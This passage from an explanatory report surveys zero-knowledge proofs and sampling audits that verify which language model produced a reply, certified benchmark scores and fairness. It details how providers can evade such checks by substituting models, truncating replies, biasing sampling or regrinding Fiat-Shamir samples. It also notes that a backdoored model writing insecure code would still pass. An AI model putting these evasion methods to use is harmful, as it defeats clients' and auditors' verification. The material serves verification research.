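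This system needs a separate proof for each token a language model generates, and proving one token from nanoGPT took 46 minutes. A test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken 32 days on the same machine. South and colleagues concluded that their system was too slow for the largest models. FlashProve, a later system, is fast enough for short answers. It needs about nine seconds of GPU time to prove a one-token answer from a model with 1.6 million times as many weights as nanoGPT.

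### Linking the score to a reply

Suppose a provider publishes the commitment C_W and a test set D of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the committed model answers 850 of them correctly. A client who later sends the prompt x and receives the reply y needs two proofs:

- The attestation proves that the provider knows weights W that match C_W and score 850 out of 1,000 on D.
- The proof of inference proves that the provider knows weights W that match C_W and satisfy y = F(W, x, r).

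Since the commitment is binding, both proofs must be about the same weights, so the model that scored 85% also produced the reply. If the provider answered with a cheaper model that scores 78%, the proof would match a different commitment and the client would reject it. The client has to check the attestation only once and can then rely on it for every reply with a valid proof for C_W.

The client also needs to confirm that the attestation covers the whole test. A provider that left out 100 of the 150 wrong answers could report 850 out of 900, or 94%. Both proofs must also use the same procedure F, because a score earned with a long hidden system prompt or longer reasoning is weak evidence of the quality of replies produced without them. If the provider serves an integer model, the attested score already includes any accuracy lost in the conversion.

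In South and colleagues' system, the provider can send the reply immediately and the proof later, or make a proof only when a client challenges a reply. A late proof shows that the committed model gives this reply to this prompt, but not that the provider ran that model before sending the reply. This hardly matters to a client who only wants the committed model's answer.

### The margin of error and the cost

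A test score is an estimate, even if the provider proves it correctly. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% margin of error for a score of 85% is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) = 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The model's accuracy on the whole pool could easily be 83% or 87%. Cryptography cannot reduce this margin, because it comes from the choice of questions and not from any doubt about the calculation. Halving it takes four times as many questions, and therefore four times as much proving.

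Different models can also have nearly the same score. One reseller appeared to have substituted Qwen2.5-7B for the much larger GPT-4o-mini, and the two models scored within two points of each other on GPQA. A client who saw only a certificate that the model scored at least 42% could not tell which of the two had answered, so a certified score does not replace a proof of inference.

At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens per second, proving 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each takes about 2.6 GPU-hours, or about $6.50 at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. FlashProve's single-token proofs are enough for multiple-choice answers. Proving a million requests of this length every day would take about 2,600 GPU-hours a day, or 108 GPUs running around the clock. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a study of zero-knowledge audits for AI software, also finds that full proofs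 suit on-demand audits, and recommends sampling for services that handle many requests.

The attestation is less convenient for the client. A bundle of 1,000 FlashProve proofs would be about 19 gigabytes and take hours to check. The provider would have to compress the bundle into one short proof, or clients would have to rely on an auditor who had checked it.

### Fairness between groups

A fairness certificate works like an accuracy certificate, but the proof ends with a different calculation. Demographic parity, a common measure, compares how often two groups receive a favorable decision. If a lender's model approves 300 of 500 applicants from group A and 225 of 500 from group B, the approval rates are 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The model passes if the gap is no larger than a public threshold.

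Another measure, equalized odds, compares error rates between groups, such as how often the model rejects applicants who would have repaid. If the groups repay at different rates, a model can have equal error rates and still fail demographic parity. A proof can show that a model meets either definition, but people have to decide which one is appropriate.

The result also depends on the applicants in the test data. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, address this by testing the model on the decisions that real clients receive. Their system works in three phases:

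1. The provider commits to a model and proves that its fairness gap is below the threshold on a dataset of the provider's choice.
2. During normal service, the client signs each application and the provider signs each decision. The client sends the auditor a hash of both, which reveals neither. This takes about a quarter of a second.
3. The provider later proves that the gap across all its recorded decisions is below the threshold. It also proves, for a random sample from each group, that the decisions came from the committed model and match the clients' hashes.

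An unrepresentative dataset in the first phase doesn't help the provider, because the third phase would expose the unfairness. The auditor can check just a sample of decisions because a provider would have to falsify many of them to change the gap between groups noticeably. If the auditor samples ν decisions from each group, a provider that misstates the gap by ε escapes detection with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. For a misstatement of 0.01 and 3,800 decisions per group, that bound is about five in a billion.

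For simple logistic regression models, an audit of this size took about 83 minutes on a laptop. Franzese and colleagues estimate that a neural network with 42.5 million weights would need 9.7 seconds per client query. Their proofs are interactive, so a provider cannot publish them as it could a zkSNARK. The method also assumes that clients report their group truthfully and that the provider does not invent clients.

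*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that also covers training. The developer proves that it trained the committed model on a committed dataset, then proves the result of any calculation an auditor requests about the data or the weights. The system was tested on image classifiers and a small movie recommender. An audit for demographic disparity cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. The images were of flowers, so the experiment measured the cost of such an audit but not the fairness of any model. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against a developer that manipulates the training data.

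A fairness proof can also avoid test data altogether. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) derives a bound on a model's unfairness from its weights and proves that bound. The system took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. This is much faster than proving the network's decisions one by one, but each kind of model needs its own bound. The paper derives bounds for logistic regression and deep neural networks.

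A bank's customer may care more about her own application than about group averages. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each person a certificate of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive the same decision. The certificate contains a distance, and the model would give the same decision to anyone whose unprotected characteristics lie within that distance of the customer's, whatever their gender or other protected characteristic. To find the distance, the prover searches outward from the customer's data until it reaches a point where the decision could change. It repeats the search for each value of the protected characteristic and reports the smallest result.

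On a German credit dataset, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to generate and occupied 43.5 kilobytes. The networks had only two hidden layers of two to eight units each, and Yadav and colleagues warn that the search may be impractical for very large models.

All these systems deal with classifiers, scores or recommendations, not free text. Franzese and colleagues' method could still apply to a language model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to shortlist a job applicant, because it accepts any proof of inference as a component. At FlashProve's speed, proving 7,600 decisions on 1,024-token applications would take about 20 GPU-hours, not counting the method's other checks.

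### The same model for every client

Fairness can also mean that a provider treats all its clients alike, which a proof of inference does not guarantee by itself. A provider could give journalists and regulators the commitment to its best model, and everyone else the commitment to a cheaper one. Every client would receive valid proofs, and none would notice the difference without comparing commitments.

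Yadav and colleagues call the missing property model uniformity. To get it, the provider has to publish one commitment that everyone can see before it starts serving clients. The public registry that Solberg assumes for Sable would work, as long as it shows every visitor the same entry. A provider could still offer a cheaper model or release a new version, but it would have to list each one separately, and clients could see which commitment their replies matched.

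A provider can use the same weights for every client and still serve them unequally, for example by adding a hidden system prompt that tells the model to keep some clients' answers short. In Song's design, the public commitment therefore also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the sampling rule. The provider can still answer some clients more slowly or refuse their requests, although the design includes a public policy on refusals and deadlines.

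Giving all of a provider's clients the same model doesn't make it fair between groups either. If the model rejects qualified applicants from one group too often, every client gets a model with that flaw.

### Choosing the questions after the commitment

A provider that knows the test can train a model to pass it. South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs would accept a model that does well on the published benchmarks and badly on everything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider could certify a model at over 99% accuracy on a known test set even though it scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source.

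One remedy is to keep the questions secret. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could maintain a private benchmark and publish only its hash, so that everyone knows each model took the same test. The public would have to trust whoever wrote the questions, though further proofs could establish some facts about the questions themselves. The provider would also still see the questions, because it has to run the model on them to make the proof.

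The order of events therefore matters more than secrecy. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a protocol for language models in which the auditor reveals the test only after the developer has committed to the weights:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which results are acceptable. The developer builds the circuit.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
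4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and proves the result.

The developer can no longer adapt the model after learning what is in the test. Liang and colleagues' protocol also avoids proving the training process, which would take far more computation. It only has to prove a forward pass, however long the training took. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights.

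The default measure is loss, which is closely related to perplexity. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the actual next tokens, their product is 0.1 and the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Dividing the loss by three, the number of tokens, gives 0.77, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.15. Measuring loss doesn't require the model to write anything, so nobody has to grade its answers.

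An auditor can use the same calculation for other purposes. The difference in loss between two sets of texts is one measure of fairness, and might show that the model predicts one dialect better than another. An unusually low loss on a particular document suggests that the model memorized it. To test safety, the auditor can measure the probability the model assigns to a suitable refusal. But a model that assigns a refusal high probability in the test might still comply when someone rephrases the request. Liang and colleagues caution against reading a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

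The estimated proving time for a 512-token text is 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models take up 17 to 20 MiB. These totals are sums of separate timings of the model's operations on artificial data, not measurements of complete proofs of real models. Even if accurate, they amount to only about 9 to 12 tokens per second for the smaller models, far below FlashProve's speed on a much larger one. The order of the steps is the more useful contribution, since any proof system that supports commitments could adopt it.

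After the developer has seen the test texts, it can train the next version of the model on them, so Luck and colleagues recommend drawing new data continually. People who rely on the certificate must also trust the auditor not to have leaked the texts beforehand. A possible safeguard is to select the texts from a very large pool using random numbers that nobody could have known before the commitment. ZKAudit already uses public, timestamped random numbers to fix the order of the training data.

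### Grading open-ended answers

A computer can compare a multiple-choice answer with a key, but a program or a summary is harder to grade. HumanEval, for example, tests a model by having it write short programs and running them to see whether they work. If the developer publishes the programs with proofs that the model wrote them, anyone can run them and calculate the score. South and colleagues note that a developer who wants to keep the programs secret must prove that the model generated every token in the right order, and must also prove what happened when each program ran.

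Other tests use a second language model as a judge. The developer then has to commit to the judge as well and prove that it produced each grade. Otherwise, the developer could invent the grades or choose a more lenient judge after seeing the answers.

Sable proves complete replies at a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token text. At that price, proving 1,000 answers of that length would cost $64. Proving the grades would cost about another $64 if the judge were of similar size and read texts of similar length. If the judge is an open-weight integer model, the answers could be published instead of proving the grades, and anyone could repeat all 1,000 grades for about $1.30.

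The judge can also be wrong. If it favors long answers, the developer can get a high score by training its model to write at length, and the proof will certify that score. A client should look for evidence that the judge agrees with human experts before giving much weight to its grades.

### Whether the score applies to a client's own prompts

A certified score may have little relevance to a particular client's work. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which extra training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on that text from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on the kind of text it was first trained on from 1.19 to 1.63. A certificate based on fresh biomedical texts would correctly show an improvement, even though the model had become worse for a client with ordinary questions.

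The most direct solution is to test the model on the prompts clients actually send, as Franzese and colleagues do for fairness. This is harder for accuracy. An auditor can count approvals without knowing which were correct, but measuring accuracy requires the right answers, which most prompts don't come with.

A client with a specific task can write its own test. A law firm, for example, could prepare 200 multiple-choice questions about the contracts it handles and send them as ordinary requests. If each answer comes with a valid proof for C_W, the provider cannot recognize the test and switch to a better model without changing the commitment. A score of 85% would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is wider than for the public test, but the questions would match the firm's work. At FlashProve's speed, the 200 proofs would take about half a GPU-hour if each request contained 1,024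 tokens. The result would remain valid as long as later replies matched C_W and the provider kept the same settings. The firm would need new questions for each new version of the model, because the provider would have seen the old ones.

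## What does a valid proof leave unguaranteed?

A valid proof guarantees only that its statement is true. The statement y = F(W, x, r) covers a whole reply, including its random draws and where it stops, but some systems prove less. Even a complete proof of inference doesn't show whose weights the provider committed to, how much work it did or whether the answer is good. The client also has to trust the software that checks the proof.

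### Which tokens the proof covers

As Solberg notes, a default FlashProve proof checks only one token, the greedy choice after a window of text. The window is an input, so the proof does not show who wrote it. Suppose a client receives a 300-token reply with a proof for the last token. A cheaper model could have written the other 299, as long as the committed model would have chosen the same last token.

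The client could cover a whole greedy reply by asking for a separate proof of each token. With 1,024-token windows, the 300 proofs for a 300-token reply would take about 45 minutes of GPU time and 5.6 gigabytes of downloads.

FlashProve also has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply using a looser rule than greedy choice. The check's value depends on how often another model's tokens would also pass. If a cheaper model's tokens passed 95% of the time, a 100-token reply from that model would have only a 0.6% chance of passing in full, assuming independent results. At 99%, the chance would be 37%. A looser rule also lets the provider deliberately edit the reply. If two tokens pass at each of ten positions, the provider can choose among 1,024 versions of the passage.

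Sable checks that every generated token is the one the committed model and agreed decoding rule produce, so the client can attribute the whole reply to the model.

| | FlashProve, default | FlashProve, optional policy | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked | One | Every token of the reply | Every token of the reply |
| Rule for each token | Greedy choice | Looser than greedy choice | Greedy choice or seeded sampling |
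| Checks random draws | No | No | Yes |
| Detects a reply cut short | No | No | Yes |

### Random draws and early endings

FlashProve does not check random sampling. Suppose a client asks for a hotel recommendation, and the model gives one hotel a 60% probability and another 30%. If both names pass the looser rule, a provider that earns a commission from the second hotel could recommend it every time. Biased draws would also mislead a researcher who repeats a prompt to measure how often a model refuses it. In Sable, the seed determines each draw, and the provider cannot choose the seed.

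If the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes FlashProve's check, even though the cut can change its meaning. "You can take this medicine every day unless you are pregnant" becomes dangerous advice if it stops after "day". Sable's stopping rule prevents such cuts, but the client must read the decoding policy in the statement, which includes the temperature, the stop tokens and the maximum length. A proof that a reply ended at a 20-token limit is valid but useless to a client who asked for up to 500 tokens.

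FlashProve-Next, Song's design, covers sampling and stopping but tolerates some errors. It proves that the share of the computation outside the rounding limits and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are both below public thresholds, which are 50% by default. Song chose these defaults to catch common shortcuts, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, which makes every part of the computation wrong. A provider can choose lower thresholds, but proving then takes longer. At the default setting, a valid proof does not rule out changes to a few words.

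### Whose weights are behind the commitment

A proof links a reply to the weights behind C_W, not to a model's name. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) calls this guarantee "commitment-relative". A provider could commit to a small model, advertise it under the name of a large one, and produce valid proofs for every reply. The client needs other evidence to know which model the weights belong to.

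For an open-weight model, the evidence is the public checkpoint (the file of weights the developer released), because anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from it. FlashProve's commitment also depends on random values that hide the weights, so the provider would have to publish those values before anyone else could recompute it.

A valid proof also covers only the checkpoint the provider used, which may differ from the original model. Solberg reports that Anthropic tested FlashProve on a third party's 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. Those proofs cover the 4-bit version, not the weights Meta published. Similarly, Sable's proofs cover the integer model, not the 16-bit original.

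If the weights are secret, an auditor could inspect them at the developer's offices, compute the commitment and compare it with the public one. The auditor could also look at training records to see where the weights came from. Clients would have to trust the auditor, but one inspection would cover every later reply from that model.

An inspection could also check that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, as Sable's soundness theorem assumes. Larger weights could push a sum past the prime p, and a false calculation might then pass. Anyone can check the range for an open-weight model, and Solberg suggests that the provider of a closed model prove it once per release.

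A certified score is a third kind of evidence. Nobody has to see the weights to obtain it, but it is better evidence of how well a model performs than of which model answered.

### How much work the provider did

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed that a valid proof does not reveal how much computation the provider spent on a reply. Clients who pay by model size should therefore not treat the proof as evidence of how much computing time the provider used.

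A proof also does not show that the provider did new computation for the request. Under greedy decoding, Sable's proof for a given prompt and reply is always the same, so a provider can store it and send it again when someone repeats the prompt. Solberg considers this harmless because the client still gets the reply the model would have produced.

A valid proof also doesn't show where the computation ran. Song explains that it shows the provider has a record of a correct computation, but not which GPU performed it. A hospital that must keep patient data in one country would need separate evidence of where the provider ran the model and what it did with the prompt afterward.

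### Whether the answer is true, safe or useful

A proof of inference is just as valid if the model invented a legal citation, gave instructions for something dangerous or misunderstood the question.

The prompt may contain false information. Many services let a model search the web and add the results to its input. If a website lists the wrong opening hours and the model repeats them, the proof will still be valid. Song explicitly states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee that such results are true.

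A proof also cannot reveal a flaw that was already in the weights when the provider committed to them. If someone had trained the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentioned a particular company, that code would still come with a valid proof. Proofs can reveal that an intruder later changed the weights, but finding the original flaw requires testing or inspecting the model.

Services may also use separate models to block unsafe replies or summarize a model's hidden reasoning. A proof about the main model does not show that a safety filter ran or that a summary is accurate. Song leaves these models out of the first version of FlashProve-Next, but a provider could cover them by committing to each one separately.

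A proof can still be useful when the answer is bad. A client who received dangerous advice with a Sable proof could use the proof to show a third party that the committed model generated all of the advice, so the provider could not dismiss the evidence as a forged screenshot. But the client would have to disclose the prompt, because it is part of the statement being proved.

### What the checker itself must trust

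These guarantees depend on a verifier that rejects false statements. The verifier could fail to do so because of an error in the protocol's mathematics, in the specification of exactly what the protocol should prove, or in the program that carries out the check.

The guarantee also depends on the client's software. In Solberg's system, the client has to split the prompt into tokens itself, because the statement contains token numbers, not text. If the client's software used the server's tokens without checking them, it could accept a valid proof about a different prompt.

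Mathematical errors are a risk. Bailey and Miller (2024) note that published security proofs for SNARKs sometimes contain flaws that other researchers later have to correct. In response, they built a framework for such proofs in Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language and a program checks every step. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* presents a Lean formalization of VEIL, a method of adding zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems.

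FlashProve includes Lean proofs that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that its Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster C++ verifier, which clients would normally use, has no such proof. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that they are equivalent, but tests cannot rule out a malformed proof that only the C++ verifier would accept. In an important dispute, a client could also run the Lean verifier.

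The prover has also had only ordinary testing. Clients don't need to trust it, because a correct verifier will reject any false proof, but the provider does. If a bug made the prover reuse random values that should be fresh, for example, its proofs could leak information about the weights while still passing every check.

Pogorelec reports Anthropic's warning that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the intended guarantee, and the developers supply an interactive visualizer to help. If the Lean version left out one of the model's operations, the soundness theorem could still be true, but it would be about a different model.

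Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about mathematics, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A plausible-looking Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

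If a security theorem were true but weaker than readers assume, the problem would be harder to notice because the proof would still pass. Xena found a similar gap in mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed it did.

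Lean has also had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false theorem. A mismatch between FlashProve's theorem and its C++ code seems a more serious concern, since Lean does not check that code.

The other systems have weaker formal support. Sable has a pen-and-paper security proof, and Solberg lists a machine-checked version as future work. Song checked the soundness of FlashProve-Next and several of its components in Lean, but the zero-knowledge proof for its newer prover is still incomplete.

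### Flaws in existing SNARK software

Developers have used SNARKs for years in other fields, especially blockchains, and their experience shows where mistakes tend to occur. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) examines 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024, drawn from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects.

Many were ordinary programming errors, such as failing to check an input or letting a number exceed its allowed range. Others were specific to proof systems. A common one is the under-constrained circuit, which accepts values it should reject because the developer forgot a condition. Suppose a circuit needs the positive square root of 25 but checks only that the prover's value squares to 25. In a field with p = 1,009, the value 5 passes, but so does 1,004, the field's version of −5. An honest prover would always supply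 5, so testing with honest proofs would not reveal the problem. The missing bound Solberg discovered while developing Sable was a similar flaw.

Some errors came from the original papers on several proof systems, which left out details. Developers who followed these papers wrote insecure software, and the resulting vulnerabilities became known as "Frozen Heart". Chaliasos and colleagues also point out that developers often move checks out of the circuit into the surrounding application to save proving time. If the application then omits one of those checks, the proof offers no protection.

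The survey counts reported flaws, not the share of systems that have one, so it cannot show how likely FlashProve or Sable is to contain a serious error. But proving a language model's computation requires constraints for many kinds of operation, including rounding, softmax and the choice of experts, and developers could leave out a necessary constraint in any of them.

Formal methods could eventually be used to verify the code that clients run. *ArkLib* describes a Lean library of machine-checked components, including sumcheck, polynomial commitments and the Fiat–Shamir transform. Tools such as Aeneas and Hax can translate Rust programs into Lean, where developers can prove that the code meets its specification. FlashProve's everyday verifier is in C++, so its developers would need to rewrite it in Rust or find a different tool.

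Clients can also limit the damage by keeping their proofs. If someone finds a bug in the verifier program, a client can recheck old proofs with a corrected version to find any that should have failed. This would not work if the flaw were in the protocol itself, because the corrected program would still follow the same faulty rules.

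## Is it enough to prove a random sample of the work?

A provider could save computing time by proving only a few whole replies, or only a few pieces of the computation behind each reply. Either kind of sampling can expose a provider that cheats often, but it gives little protection to a client who depends on a single reply.

### Committing before the sample is known

Sampling works only if the provider commits to its work before it learns what the verifier will check. Otherwise the provider could do the checked part honestly and cheat on the rest.

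When the sample consists of whole replies, each reply can serve as its own commitment. Once the client has a reply y, the provider can produce a valid proof of inference only if the committed model gives y. If the provider also signs each reply, it can't later deny having sent it. When a proof covers only pieces of the computation, the provider must also commit to the intermediate values. Otherwise it could invent values to suit the pieces the verifier picked.

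If the Fiat–Shamir transform alone chooses the sample, by hashing the provider's commitment, the provider can keep changing the commitment until the sample misses the false pieces. Lim and Yong (2026) tested this attack on a version of their system that chooses samples this way, in *Seal, Then Sample*. The attacker falsifies some of GPT-2's activations, commits to them and checks which pieces the hash selects. If the sample includes a false piece, the attacker changes the commitment and tries again, which takes 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. When each sample had a 65% chance of exposing the cheat, the attacker needed three attempts on average.

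One remedy is to choose the sample with a random number, from the auditor or a public source, that nobody knew when the provider committed. The provider must register exactly one commitment per request, or it could prepare several and use whichever one passes the draw. It could also refuse to continue after an unfavorable draw, so a refusal must count as a failed check. The other remedy is to take so many samples that even an enormous number of private attempts to find a favorable draw would fail.

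### Auditing whole replies

If proving a reply takes 72 times as much compute as generating it, proving 1% of replies adds 72% to the compute used for inference. A provider would need 72 GPUs making proofs for every 100 GPUs that serve clients, instead of the 7,200 needed to prove every reply.

If a provider substitutes 5% of its replies at random, each audit has a 95% chance of picking a genuine one. The probability that 60 audits miss every substitution is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The number of audits needed depends on the share of substituted replies, not on total traffic.

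| Share of replies substituted | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A provider that answers a million similar requests a day could therefore prove 60 of them for about 0.4% of its inference cost. An individual client learns much less. If a client sends 500 requests and receives proofs for 1% of them, those five audits would miss a 5% substitution rate 77% of the time. Clients can pool their results, but a provider might cheat only one of them. If it substitutes half the replies to a client that accounts for 0.1% of its traffic, the clients would need about 6,000 audits between them to have a 95% chance of finding a substitution.

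*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of whole replies for ordinary floating-point serving. The server records the scores behind each token choice and sends a commitment to them with the reply. The auditor poses as an ordinary client until it has received both. The server must then recompute the scores for the same tokens, using the committed model at full precision, and prove how much they differ from the recorded scores. The proof also covers the token count, because a provider could otherwise bill for hidden reasoning that the model never did.

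Rounding causes small differences in the scores, and a different model causes larger ones. For LLaMA3-70B, the recorded and recomputed probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017% of token choices when the server used 16-bit numbers as advertised. The figure was 1.7% when the server used 8-bit numbers and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-weight version. (The measure is total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two distributions equal.)

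The test must almost never fail an honest provider, so it flags only extreme cases. It caught 42% to 99% of replies from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of replies from an 8-bit version. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit has a 1% chance of recognizing a bad reply. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so it takes about 3,000 audits to have a 95% chance of exposing it. Guo and colleagues allow three flagged replies per 3,000 audits in case of false alarms, which lowers the chance that the provider fails to about 35%. At 3,000 audits a day, the provider would still almost certainly fail within a month.

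Recording the scores needed for audits reduced the server's throughput by at most 1%. The prototype ran its audits in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement of which software is running, instead of using zkSNARKs. These audits took 400 to 900 times as long as GPU inference. The experiments therefore do not show how much computing power a zkSNARK of the full-precision computation would require.

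### When penalties deter cheating

A provider that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Lim and Yong write this condition as

a × p × F > g

where a is the probability of an audit, p is the probability that the audit detects the cheat, F is the penalty and g is the gain from cheating once. Suppose a substitution saves the provider 0.1 cents, the provider proves 1% of replies, and a proof always exposes a substitution. The penalty then has to exceed 10 cents for each substitution found, which a contract could easily provide for.

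Anchuri and colleagues suggest that clients could pay only for replies that pass verification. Losing the payment for a single reply is a weak penalty unless audits are frequent. If substituting a cheaper model saves the provider half the price of a reply, the provider profits from substitution unless clients check at least half of the replies.

Lim and Yong note that the condition fails if nobody enforces deadlines or if the provider can influence the random draw. Penalties, like damage to reputation, have little effect on anonymous resellers and intruders.

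Penalties do little to protect a client who depends on one critical reply. With a 1% audit rate, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks it. The gain from tampering with it may also be far greater than the saving from a cheaper model. If a false answer about a merger were worth $1 million to someone at the provider, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to deter them, and it would still come after the client had acted on the answer. This client needs a full proof of that reply before acting on it. Sable's cost is 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token text, so the price would rarely be an obstacle, but the provider has to offer proofs on request.

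### Proving a few chunks of the model

Lim and Yong's system, Sampled Layerwise Proofs, divides an integer model into chunks, two for each layer and three for the steps outside the layers. As in NanoZK, the provider commits to the activations at every boundary and can prove each chunk separately. But here it proves only a random selection of chunks, plus the first and last every time, which connect the computation to the prompt and the reply.

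The table shows results for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights and 47 chunks, on a text of at most eight tokens.

| Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of catching one bad chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last only | 62.5 s | 76 KiB | 0% |
| 5 more | 276.8 s | 1.8 MiB | 11% |
| 10 more | 324.7 s | 5.1 MiB | 22% |
| All 47 | 1,256 s | 26 MiB | 100% |

The last column assumes that the bad chunk is one of the 45 in the middle. Against a single bad chunk, proving random chunks is no better than auditing whole replies. Proving five random chunks takes 22% as long as a full proof and catches the fault 11% of the time. In the same total time, a provider could fully prove 22% of its replies and catch 22% of the faults.

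Sampling chunks is much more effective when many are bad. If 23 of the 45 middle chunks were bad, five samples would catch at least one 98% of the time. A provider that runs a cheaper model should produce mostly bad chunks, because its activations don't follow from the committed weights. But a provider that only wants to change the answer can run most of the model honestly, falsify the activations at one boundary and recompute everything after it. This produces only one bad chunk but saves almost no computation, so sampling is better at catching cost-cutting than tampering.

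Lim and Yong also ran Llama-2-70B once, on a computer with two terabytes of memory. The integer model took 13.5 hours to run on the computer's processors, again for at most eight tokens. They then proved five of the model's 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, and checking the 4.3 MiB proof took 46 seconds. Three of the five chunks were chosen at random, so a single bad chunk had a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of being caught. To catch the same fault with 95% probability, the auditor would need 160 independent audits. Even if the auditor checked every reply, the penalty would have to be at least 54 times the gain to deter cheating.

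The provider can also prove several requests together. Twelve short requests to TinyLlama took 182 seconds, compared with about 99 seconds for one. All twelve share the same random sample, so they count as one audit. The system is not zero-knowledge. Both authors work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the protocol commercially.

### Opening random paths

Anchuri and colleagues, from Offchain Labs, the City University of New York and the University of Tartu, dispense with arithmetic proofs altogether. The provider runs the model and uses a Merkle tree to commit to the execution trace, the list of all the activations. The client then checks one path through the model:

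1. It picks a random value in the output layer.
2. The provider reveals that value, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and shows that they match its commitments.
3. The client recalculates the value from these numbers.
4. It picks one of the revealed activations at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated values would be less reliable than checking a path, because two models may differ little in their early layers. A path always includes the later layers, where the differences are usually larger, and it ends at the input, which the client knows.

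For Llama-2-7B, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and opening a value in the tree took 0.007 milliseconds on average. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference for the same model on the same computer. The client's check took 12 milliseconds, versus 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes versus 183 kilobytes. It also reveals some of the weights, so the method suits open-weight models better than closed ones.

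In exchange for speed, the method gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. It covers a provider that honestly runs a different model and commits to that model's activations, as long as the two models behave differently enough. To test whether such models produce different activations, they compared two versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier. One distinguished dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. Both recognized dogs well, but their activations differed measurably on all 176,100 paths tested. The activations of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B also differed in every block of layers, with the smallest differences near the input and the largest near the output.

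Anchuri and colleagues then tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B by numerical optimization. None of about 3.5 million paths came close to the genuine activations. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the experiments measured distance from the genuine activations, which the client doesn't have. The client can check only whether the revealed values are consistent with one another, and a forger might find consistent values that are far from the genuine ones.

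Security against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models. Llama-2-7B's main activations are 4,096 values wide. If a provider falsifies one value in a layer of that width, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it, so catching it with 95% probability would take about 12,000 paths.

Other researchers have built similar lightweight checks. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports adding 0.97% to the prover's time and 0.12% to the verifier's on LLaMA2. CommitLLM, a protocol described by the University of Buenos Aires, leaves normal GPU serving in place and lets clients check replies on an ordinary processor without a full proof of each one. Lim and Yong point out that a committed trace can still contain false values outside the part the verifier checks.

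### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next (Song, independent researcher, November 2026) checks floating-point rounding in only a sample of the operations. After each reply, the prover commits to the recorded computation, and a hash of that commitment determines which operations it must prove. Operations that take more compute are more likely to be selected.

The samples come from three pools: the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the choices of tokens. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computation. If all the computation were in one pool, a provider could use a cheaper model for the entire reply, and only about 5% of the pool would be bad work.

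If a fraction σ of a pool is bad, k random samples miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. When half the work is bad, seven samples catch it 99% of the time. But the provider can retry in private, as in the attack on GPT-2. Song therefore allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service and requires the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. Half of that allowance is for sampling, which gives

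2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹

For σ = 0.5, k has to be 105. A smaller fraction of bad work is harder to hit, so it takes more samples.

| Bad fraction to catch | Samples per pool | Samples in all three pools |
|---|---|---|
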